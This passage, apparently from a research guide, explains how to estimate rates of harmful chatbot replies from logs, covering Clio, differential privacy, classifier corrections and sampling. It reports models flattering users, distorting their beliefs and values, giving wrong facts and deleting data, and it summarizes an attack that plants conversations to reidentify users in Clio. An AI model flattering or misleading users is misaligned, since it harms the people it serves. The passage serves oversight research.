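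The same study gives a rough idea of how much the choice of users matters. When OpenAI based its predictions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. WildChat's conversations are also older, so the different users explain only part of that gap.

Consent could distort an estimate in the painkiller example. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 people who asked about the dose allow analysis and 40,000 do not. In both groups, 2.5 percent of people with short conversations and 15 percent of those with long ones get a wrong reply. People who opt out tend to have longer conversations.

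| | Allow analysis | Opt out | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who asked | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with long conversations | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| People who got a wrong reply | 3,000 | 4,500 | 7,500 |
| Rate | 5% | 11.25% | 7.5% |

An investigator who applied the consenting users' rate to everyone would report 5,000 people misled and miss 2,500. The size of the error is easy to calculate when both rates are known:

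error = share left out × (rate among those included − rate among those left out)

Here the bias is 0.4 × (5 − 11.25), or −2.5 percentage points. More data from consenting users would not reduce it. Even with all 60,000 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4.8 to 5.2 percent, far below the true rate of 7.5 percent.

If the developer has recorded the length of every conversation, including those it may not read, the investigator can correct the estimate. Applying the rates of 2.5 and 15 percent to the mix of short and long conversations among all users gives 7.5 percent. This works only because conversation length explains the whole difference between the groups. In a real incident, the groups may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, so the corrected estimate could still be too high or too low. Without information about the people who opted out, the investigator can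 only give upper and lower bounds.

### Keeping more, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to stop deleting records as soon as someone reports a plausible fault, without waiting for confirmation. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A pause mainly hurts users who were told that their chats would be deleted, and in some countries it may conflict with privacy law.

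Keeping a random sample would reduce that problem. If the developer in the painkiller example had kept 1 percent of the week's 50 million conversations, it would have 500,000. About 1,200 of those would concern the dose, and 80 would contain a wrong reply. The developer could then estimate the rate of wrong replies at 6.7 percent, give or take 1.4 percentage points, and still delete the other 99 percent of conversations on schedule. For a fault a hundred times rarer, the same sample would probably contain one case or none.

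A developer can also keep numbers after it deletes the text. It might record, for each day, product and model version, how many conversations concerned medication and how many of those a classifier flagged. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for flagged chats five years longer than the chats, and its Clio system can summarize usage without showing employees the conversations. Such records reveal much less about individuals, but investigators can use them only to answer questions that someone thought of before the text was deleted. Engineers cannot run a classifier built in June on text deleted in May, or check whether the scores that text received were right. Investigators also cannot calculate a rate from the scores for flagged chats alone, because they don't know how many chats the classifier examined.

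For customers with zero data retention, the only full record may be the customer's own. A developer could send these customers a classifier to run on their logs and ask them to return only the counts. The customers would have to pay for storage and accept the risk of a leak, and many may have kept no logs. A hospital that found wrong doses in its logs might choose not to report them for fear of being sued.

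## Analyzing conversations without people reading them

Even a developer that still has its logs may not want people to read them, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses, lawsuits and employers. A company that handles millions of conversations a day also could not hire enough readers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built to address both problems. Language models read the conversations, and most staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, but most research on it uses the name Clio.

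### How Clio works

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in six steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and notes some of its attributes, such as the language and what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. A second model turns each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
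3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters, often thousands of them.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 descriptions from each remaining cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence summary that set the cluster apart.
6. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.

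Analysts then browse the clusters, which Clio arranges from broad subjects to narrow ones. In 2024, running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The sampling method affects the estimated rate. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations at random, which gives each one equal weight. At other times they sampled replies at random and kept the conversation around each reply, which favors long conversations. Long conversations have more chances to include a bad reply, so the second method would tend to give a higher rate.

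To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right subject, compared with 5 percent for guessing. On artificial chats about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84 percent, partly, the researchers think, because the models were evasive about them. Staff also checked 200 real conversations and found that Clio had described 96 percent of them accurately. Most errors were in long conversations that covered several subjects, some of which the description left out.

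In the privacy test, a language model checked a sample of 5,000 conversations for information that could identify a person or a small group. It found such information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the descriptions of single conversations, and none of the cluster summaries. The model had classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly, so it probably missed little. But the test measured accidental leaks, so it provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could extract.

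### From finding a pattern to counting it

Clio is most useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. In one case, it grouped many requests for search-engine keywords on a single subject, sent from many different accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but the accounts turned out to belong to a coordinated spam operation.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés and people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. An incident investigator could make the same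 comparison before relying on a classifier's count.

Safety investigations like these follow looser privacy rules than Anthropic's published research. They skip the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and a small group of authorized staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. An internal investigation of a harmful model behavior would probably work the same way, with staff reading some of the conversations.

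The size of a cluster is a poor estimate of how often a behavior occurred. Suppose the developer in the painkiller example ran Clio on its 1 percent sample of 500,000 conversations, of which about 1,200 concern the dose and 80 contain a wrong reply. If Clio grouped the conversations by what the user asked for, the wrong replies would be in the same clusters as the right ones, because the questions were the same. The investigator could learn something about exposure from the cluster sizes, but not how often the model gave a wrong reply.

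Grouping by the model's answers might not help either. The 80 wrong replies could split into three clusters of fewer than 30 each, and with a minimum cluster size of 50, Clio would discard all three.

Other problems affect even large clusters. K-means puts each conversation in one cluster, even if the conversation covers three subjects. Two clusters may also describe the same behavior, and cluster sizes depend on how many clusters the analyst asks for. When staff reviewed real clusters, an average of 3 percent of the conversations in each did not clearly belong there. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 500,000 conversations would not clearly belong in their clusters, more than 12 times the number that mention the dose. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviors and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

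A better way to count is to have a model answer the same question about every conversation, using the clusters only to decide what to ask. Even then, a large sample may contain very few cases. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.002 percent of US conversations included a request that broke the company's election rules. If all 250,000 were from the US, that would be five conversations, and another sample of the same size could easily have contained two or nine.

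### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used this approach to measure "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe, value or do things that they would not have chosen with a clear head. They used three scales:

- *Reality distortion*, such as telling a user who suspects a government plot that they are right
- *Value judgment distortion*, such as declaring a user's partner "toxic" when the user has handed over the moral judgment
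- *Action distortion*, such as writing a breakup message that the user sends word for word

Each scale has four levels: none, mild, moderate, and severe. The scales exclude ordinary task failures, such as incorrect code, and role-play that the user knows is fiction.

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, between December 12 and 19, 2025. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 percent. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these on every scale. Where it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, it also checked for signs that the user had been affected, which the researchers call "actualized" disempowerment.

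| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | about 0.048% (1 in 2,100) | None found |
| Action | about 0.017% (1 in 6,000) | 0.018% |

These percentages come to about 1,140 conversations in the sample with severe reality distortion potential, 720 with actualized reality distortion and 270 with actualized action distortion. Actualized action distortion can be more common than severe action distortion potential because the search for affected users included moderate cases.

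The term "actualized" is stronger than the evidence for it. Some users wrote that they had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Others adopted a conspiracy theory and appeared to act on it by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic calls this reasonable evidence but not confirmation.

The headline figures also depend on the severity threshold the researchers chose. Mild reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 60 conversations and moderate in about 1 in 245. Counting mild, moderate and severe together would give a rate of about 2.2 percent, 28 times the rate for severe alone.

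Sharma and colleagues illustrate a rate of 0.076 percent by applying it to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which gives 76,000 severe cases daily. They expect rates to differ between companies, because both the models and the people who choose them differ, so this figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

The study also doesn't describe an incident. It sampled conversations with several models working as usual, about 62 percent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A later investigator could use a count like this to get a baseline rate, which is how often the behavior occurs without the fault under investigation. They would want a separate rate for each model, measured with the same classifier.

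### How well the models rated

The published checks on these ratings are limited. To test Opus 4.5, one person labeled 50 English conversations on seven scales: the three types of distortion and four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user being in crisis. Opus matched 74 percent of the 350 labels exactly and was within one level on 96 percent.

The 96 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts any rating within one level of the label on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every label except "severe". Severe reality distortion is so rare in ordinary traffic that this rater would score about 99.9 percent there. The test set included extra severe cases, which made it harder to score well by guessing, but 50 conversations is still a very small sample.

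Errors of one level can also make the estimated severe rate far off, even if no rating is wrong by more than that. Opus rated about 6,100 conversations moderate for reality distortion and 1,140 severe. The true severe count would be 54 percent higher if a tenth of the moderate conversations should have been rated severe, and half as large if half of the severe ones should have been rated moderate.

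To check the Haiku screen, the researchers ran both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 conversations. The screen would have dropped 12 percent of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it dropped the same share of severe reality distortion cases in December, the true rate would be about 0.086 percent rather than 0.076 percent. But the screen kept 22 percent of the conversations in this test and only 7 percent in December, so the two samples were very different, and the share of cases lost may have been too. The test also treated Opus's ratings as correct, so it could not reveal cases that both models missed.

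The figures for actualized harm had the weakest checks. The researchers adjusted their instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many during the search for those examples. That is some reassurance, but the 720 conversations with actualized reality distortion came from roughly 7,200 that Opus had rated moderate or severe. If 3 percent of the 7,200 were false alarms, they would account for 216 cases, or 30 percent of the 720. For value judgments, the researchers found no real example to test with, so finding no cases is only weak evidence that there were none.

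Privacy probably explains much of this weakness. The test conversations came from people who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the full text with Anthropic. Those people are not typical users, but the researchers had committed not to view anyone's data without permission, so they could not read a random sample of everyone else's chats.

The 95 percent confidence interval for actualized reality distortion, 0.045 to 0.052 percent, does not account for these labeling errors. Correcting for them would require knowing how often Opus gave false alarms in ordinary traffic, which the study did not measure. Sharma and colleagues say that their rates are not high-precision estimates. The study does give good reason to think that such conversations were uncommon on Claude.ai, though far from unheard of. Establishing that the severe rate was 0.076 percent, rather than 0.05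 or 0.15 percent, would require better labels.

### What a single transcript leaves out

Because of privacy restrictions, the study rated each conversation in isolation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot every evening for a month whether a colleague is plotting against them, and starts a new chat each time. Each chat might deserve a mild rating, even if the person's passing suspicion has become a firm belief by the end of the month. The study would then record 30 mild conversations and no severe ones. It also couldn't determine whether its 1,140 severe cases came from 1,140 people or a few hundred who returned repeatedly.

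As with the painkiller, few people would return to the same chat to report harm that happened offline. In the actualized cases of reality distortion, most users still believed what they had been told rather than expressing regret, so they would have seen no harm to report.

Anthropic suggests studying users over time, which would help detect harm that builds up slowly. Researchers would have to link each person's conversations, and a linked history is much easier to trace to an individual than a single chat. Even a complete history would not show what happened offline, so investigators would still need to interview people.

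Anthropic deletes ordinary Claude.ai conversations too soon for them to show a long-term trend, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. Among these, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The data can't show whether Claude's behavior got worse. New Claude models had come out shortly before June, but the increase took months, and the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. A change in subjects can't fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within the riskiest subjects.

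### Searching for unhappy users

OpenAI has tried a search that starts from the user's reaction. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The models then assessed whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and grouped the problems they found. The search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

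Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centered. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and insisted there was no evidence of one nearby. In another, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have meant only certain cells, and the user later reported that all their data was gone. A judge that saw only the code would have had trouble spotting that mistake.

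This search is useful for finding faults but would be a bad way to count them. Suppose that users' moods worsen in 5 percent of conversations, and that violations occur in 2 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Of every 100,000 conversations, 100 would have both a worsening mood and a violation, and 950 would have only a violation. The search would miss about 90 percent of the violations even if the judges made no mistakes.

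It would also miss some kinds of fault more than others. Flattery tends to please users, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favorably than average. The flattery in GPT-4o might therefore have made fewer users unhappy.

The judges are improving. On Sheahan's test set, which human experts labeled, GPT-5 found real problems more reliably than the older o3 and o1, and its severity scores were closer to the experts'. The test set contained more problems than normal traffic does, so these results do not show how many false alarms the judges would raise in practice. In production conversations, the judges also picked up known differences between ChatGPT's models, such as GPT-5's less casual tone, without any hint of what to look for.

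OpenAI's method protects users' privacy less than Clio does in one respect. The judges quote the conversations as evidence, so employees who read the judges' reports can see some of what users wrote. Sheahan removed the quotations from the published examples.

### The argument over privacy

Critics of Clio object that its privacy protections depend on language models following instructions. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a prompt telling a model to leave out names may work well with one version of the model and badly with the next, and that nobody can state exactly what such a system guarantees.

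Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested how much that matters by building their own copy of Clio and filling it with public chats and invented medical conversations. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom recovered that person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. When the attack gave an answer, it was almost always right. The automatic privacy auditor failed to catch major leaks. The attack worked on fewer people when the data contained more conversations, and the researchers did not test it on Anthropic's live system.

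Annamalai and colleagues report that Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice but accepted that such attacks are a risk. The company was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter limits on who can use the tool. In an audit from a 2026 pilot that opened the tool to outside researchers, hired testers were "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant conversations in a study whose design they know.

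Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes that pilot, in which three outside teams designed studies and Anthropic collected the data. Anthropic says that each team received results from about 250,000 conversations and that staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. The copy of Clio lacked this extra barrier, although the attackers were also able to disguise the leaked details. One team, from the evaluation organization METR, studied a period that spanned the release of a new Claude model to compare usage before and after. Outsiders investigating a faulty update would want to make the same kind of comparison, but they would still depend on Anthropic to draw the sample and run the analysis.

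Liu and colleagues, who work at Google and include Kairouz, propose a replacement with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. If *x* and *x*′ are two sets of data that differ by one conversation, and *M* is the system, then for any set of possible outputs *E*:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

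A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, including someone's conversation can make any result at most about 10 percent more likely.

To achieve this, Urania adds random noise when it picks cluster centers, counts the conversations in each cluster and counts keywords. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Another model then writes the cluster's summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations. The guarantee holds even if the models don't follow their instructions. But it covers one conversation at a time, so a person with 100 conversations in the data has much weaker protection, with ε effectively 100 times as large.

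Urania would be better at showing what people discuss than how a model misbehaved, so an incident investigator using it would lose a lot of detail. Keywords such as "painkiller" and "dosage" can apply to a right answer as well as a wrong one, and a keyword list written before an incident may have no word for the new fault.

The noise is less of a problem for a plain count. If an investigator used an ε of 0.1 to publish the number of conversations about the painkiller's dose, the noise would typically shift that number by about 14. That hardly matters for a count of 1,200, and a count of 80 would still be usable, but the five election violations would be too few to distinguish from the noise.

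## Estimating a rare rate from a sample and an imperfect classifier

When a behavior is rare, even a large sample may contain few cases. Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, for example, contained about five election violations. People can check a random sample carefully, but they read too slowly to find many cases. A *classifier*, a program that labels whether each conversation shows the behavior, can process millions of conversations, but its mistakes may outnumber the real cases. Most good estimates therefore use both human review and a classifier.

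### What a random sample can show

If every conversation has the same chance of entering the sample, the investigator can calculate how far the sample's rate is likely to be from the true rate. The investigator can't do this with a set of conversations that users complained about, however large the set is.

Suppose people read 10,000 random conversations and find 3 with a harmful reply, a rate of 0.03 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) for a sample rate *s* and a sample size *n*. This gives an interval from −0.004 to 0.064 percent, but a rate cannot be negative. The method assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, which is badly wrong when the sample contains only a few cases.

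The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the sample. It keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the sample rate. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 cases in 10,000, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0.010 to 0.088 percent. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval runs from 0.006 to 0.088 percent. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count of 3 or more, or of 3 or fewer, would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, so they tend to be wider. Wilson intervals contain it about 95 percent of the time on average, but can do so less often for some rates. By either method, the true rate could be almost three times the estimate of 0.03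 percent.

A behavior may have occurred even if a sample contains no cases of it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* conversations contain no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to test OpenAI's models. In a sample of that size, a behavior with a true rate of 0.003 percent has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, so if none appears, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.003 percent. At that rate, the painkiller developer's 50 million weekly conversations would include about 1,500 cases.

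Noticing a behavior that nobody has defined yet takes more cases than finding a known one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) assumed that its audit of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations would catch any new type of misbehavior that appeared at least 10 times. A type is almost certain to appear that often if its true rate is about 0.00286 percent, which gives 20 expected cases. That rate is about seven times the one that the rule of three gives for a sample of this size.

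The precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many cases people find. With *k* cases, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k* of the estimate, so a margin of 20 percent requires about 100 cases. If the behavior occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, people would have to read about a million conversations to find that many. At two minutes each, this would take 17 people one year.

### When most flags are false

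A classifier could do that reading in hours. Its *recall* is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Suppose a classifier with 90 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate checks a million conversations, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
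| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.109 percent of conversations, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.01 percent. Its *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, is only about 8 percent. It still labels 99.9 percent of all conversations correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.99 percent correctly, so accuracy is a poor way to judge a classifier for rare behavior.

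OpenAI compared its search for distressed users to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Poor recall can make a behavior look rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged AI agents handling transactions. It recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. With recall that low, a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence that the agents were working well.

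### Correcting the flag rate

If the investigator knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can work backward from the flag rate to the true rate. Let *f* be the flag rate, *r* the recall, *a* the false-positive rate and *p* the prevalence. Some flags come from real cases and the rest from harmless conversations:

*f* = *r* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives *f* − *a* = *p* × (*r* − *a*), and therefore:

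*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and several recent papers apply it to language-model judges. It requires a judge that does better than guessing, meaning its recall exceeds its false-positive rate (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). In the example above, the correction recovers the true rate, since (0.109 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1) is 0.0001, or 0.01 percent.

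But that calculation used the correct false-positive rate. In the next table, the flag rate and recall stay the same, and only the investigator's assumed false-positive rate changes.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.066% |
| 0.1% (correct) | 0.010% |
| 0.11% | −0.001% |

If the assumed false-positive rate is 0.05 percent, the estimate is 6.6 times too high. If it is 0.11 percent, the estimate is negative, which happens whenever the assumed false-positive rate exceeds the flag rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists this as a known limitation of the method in medicine.

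Measuring the false-positive rate well enough to avoid this would take a great deal of labeling. Estimating it to within a tenth of its value would require labels for about 384,000 harmless conversations, and even then the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 0.021 percent. If those labels came from a random sample of traffic, the labelers would also have found about 38 real cases. Counting those directly gives an interval of 0.007 to 0.014 percent, which is much narrower than the corrected one.

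The correction works well for behaviors that are common compared with the classifier's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with 90 percent recall and a 30 percent false-positive rate. They gave it 1,000 items and estimated its error rates from 200 human-labeled items. Uncorrected 95 percent intervals almost never contained the true rate, while corrected ones contained it about 95 percent of the time.

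The interval has to include uncertainty about the classifier's error rates as well as sampling error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a test on 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. To get an interval, the researchers resampled the papers 10,000 times, drew new values for the two error rates each time, applied the correction and kept the middle 95 percent of the results. An investigator could do the same with chat logs by resampling users rather than individual conversations, since one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

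A false-positive rate based on 3 mistakes in 94 would be useless for estimating the rate of a behavior found in one conversation in 10,000. Recall and flags also have to be measured in the same unit. *Catching One in Five* measured recall by defect pattern but flags by message, so it presents its corrected figures only as illustrations.

#### Comparing two versions of a model

After a faulty update, the developer will want to know how much worse the new version was than the old one. Measuring the classifier's error rates once and using them for both versions can misstate that difference, though it requires fewer labels.

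*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two LLM judges to compare two models' accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers. Their raw scores put Gemma 3 behind by 13 and 12 points. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models put it behind by 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence but left the intervals too wide to be useful.

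The correction made the estimate worse because it divides by recall minus the false-positive rate. For one judge grading Gemma 3, that difference was only 0.09, so a one-point error in the flag rate became an error of more than 10 points in the corrected estimate. A change in a chatbot's tone might affect a judge in a similar way, for example if the judge tends to approve of flattery. The developer should therefore label new examples from each version.

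### Reading both piles

For a rare behavior, it is usually better to use the classifier only to sort conversations into two groups and have people read a random sample of each. The estimate then doesn't depend on error rates measured elsewhere.

Suppose a classifier checks 10 million conversations and flags 20,000. People read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find that 300 are real cases. They also read 5,000 of the unflagged conversations and find one real case.

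| | Conversations | Read | Real cases found | Estimated cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,000 | 5,400 to 6,600 |
| Not flagged | 9,980,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 50 to 11,100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 6,000 | 301 | 8,000 | about 6,000 to 17,000 |

The readers spent five-sixths of their effort on the unflagged pile, but that pile accounts for about 98 percent of the estimate's variance. The total would have been 6,000 if they had not sampled the one real case there, and 10,000 if they had found a second. The classifier's recall is just as uncertain, since it appears to be 75 percent but anything from about 35 to 99 percent would fit the data.

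A company that counted only confirmed flags would report 6,000 cases, give or take 600. That interval is much narrower, but it leaves out every case the classifier missed.

### Sampling by score

Most classifiers give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. An investigator can use the scores to choose which unflagged conversations people should read, since missed cases tend to score just below the threshold. The table divides the 9.98 million unflagged conversations into three score bands and shows two ways to allocate 5,000 readings among them. The numbers of missed cases are invented, and an investigator would not know them.

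| Score | Conversations | Missed cases | Read in a plain random sample | Read when sampling by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 80,000 | 1,600 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 360 | 451 | 2,000 |
| Lowest | 9,000,000 | 36 | 4,509 | 2,000 |

The plain sample would find one missed case on average, and sampling by score would find about 21. The investigator then has to weight each band by its size:

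missed cases = Σ (conversations in a band × share of those read that are real cases)

Without the weights, 21 cases in 5,000 would give an estimated rate of 0.42 percent, about 20 times too high. With them, the estimate is right on average, and its standard error is about 670 cases, compared with about 2,000 for a plain sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 44,000 readings to match that precision.

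Even with sampling by score, the lowest band could contain many cases. If people read 2,000 conversations from that band and find none, there could still be up to 13,500 cases in it by the rule of three. The smaller error is therefore reassuring only if the classifier almost never gives a real case a very low score, which is hardest to believe for a new kind of fault. In the painkiller example, an investigator could check this by searching the lowest band for the drug's name and reading the matching conversations separately.

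Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for disasters too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so they propose sampling more of the conversations likely to produce a failure and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine a classifier with human labels. The classifier labels everything, people label a random sample, and the investigator uses the sample to measure how far off the classifier was:

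estimate = classifier's rate overall + (people's rate in the sample − classifier's rate in the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of a million replies as flattery. People read a random 1,000 of the million and find flattery in 10 percent, while the judge flagged 13 percent of the same 1,000. The judge overcounted by 3 points in the sample, so the estimate for all the replies is 12 minus 3, or 9 percent. This improves on the readers' 10 percent because their sample contained slightly more flagged replies than average, and so probably slightly more flattery.

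*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on several real tasks. In every one, a confidence interval that treated the predictions as correct missed the true answer. A later version, PPI++, multiplies both of the classifier's rates by a number λ that reflects how informative the classifier is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the classifier is biased. If the classifier is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

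According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), this method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly *R*², the square of the correlation between the classifier's labels and the human labels. A correlation of 0.8 would save 64 percent of the labels. For a rare behavior, *R*² is approximately recall multiplied by precision, so the classifier with 90 percent recall and 8 percent precision would save only about 7 percent. People still have to read a random sample in which almost everything is harmless, so reading both piles works better for rare behaviors.

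Researchers disagree about which correction is safer. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's because prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates when the share of real cases in the labeled examples differs from the share in the traffic. A developer could easily make that mistake by reusing an old test set full of bad replies. Fiedler found PPI++ more dependable because a judge's error rates can change from one model to the next, which makes Rogan and Gladen's correction less reliable. For a single incident, a fresh random sample of the faulty version's traffic would avoid both problems.

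Sometimes using a judge doesn't make the estimate more precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For the same number of human labels, none of the judges gave a more precise corrected estimate than the labels alone. On an easier benchmark, even a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, improved precision.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

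OpenAI faced all of these problems when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. It published these figures in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15%, explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05%, explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent |
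| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. By the same calculation, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. People also disagree about whether such shares are small.

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how many such messages each person sent.

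False positives alone could also produce figures this small. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, the measured rate would be 0.01 percent even if no user had psychosis or mania. An even lower error rate could produce the figure for the share of users. If people send 20 messages a week, wrongly flagging 0.0035 percent of messages would count 0.07 percent of users by mistake.

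OpenAI published its figures without the classifier's recall, its false-positive rate or a confidence interval, so outsiders cannot correct them. False positives could have made the figures too high, though nothing suggests that all the flags were false, and low recall could just as easily have made them too low. OpenAI did warn that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly, and that it had to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

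These shares describe what users brought to ChatGPT. OpenAI published only relative changes in how well the model replied. Compared with the GPT-5 version of August 15, the updated model gave 65 percent fewer bad replies in conversations about suicide and in challenging conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, and about 80 percent fewer in conversations where users seemed too attached to it. A 65 percent fall in bad replies could be a drop from 20 percent of such conversations to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

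OpenAI's test scores can't be used to estimate how often bad replies occur in ordinary traffic. The share of bad replies fell from 73 to 8 percent on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, but OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it says that error rates on these tests do not represent that traffic.

### When experts disagree about a bad reply

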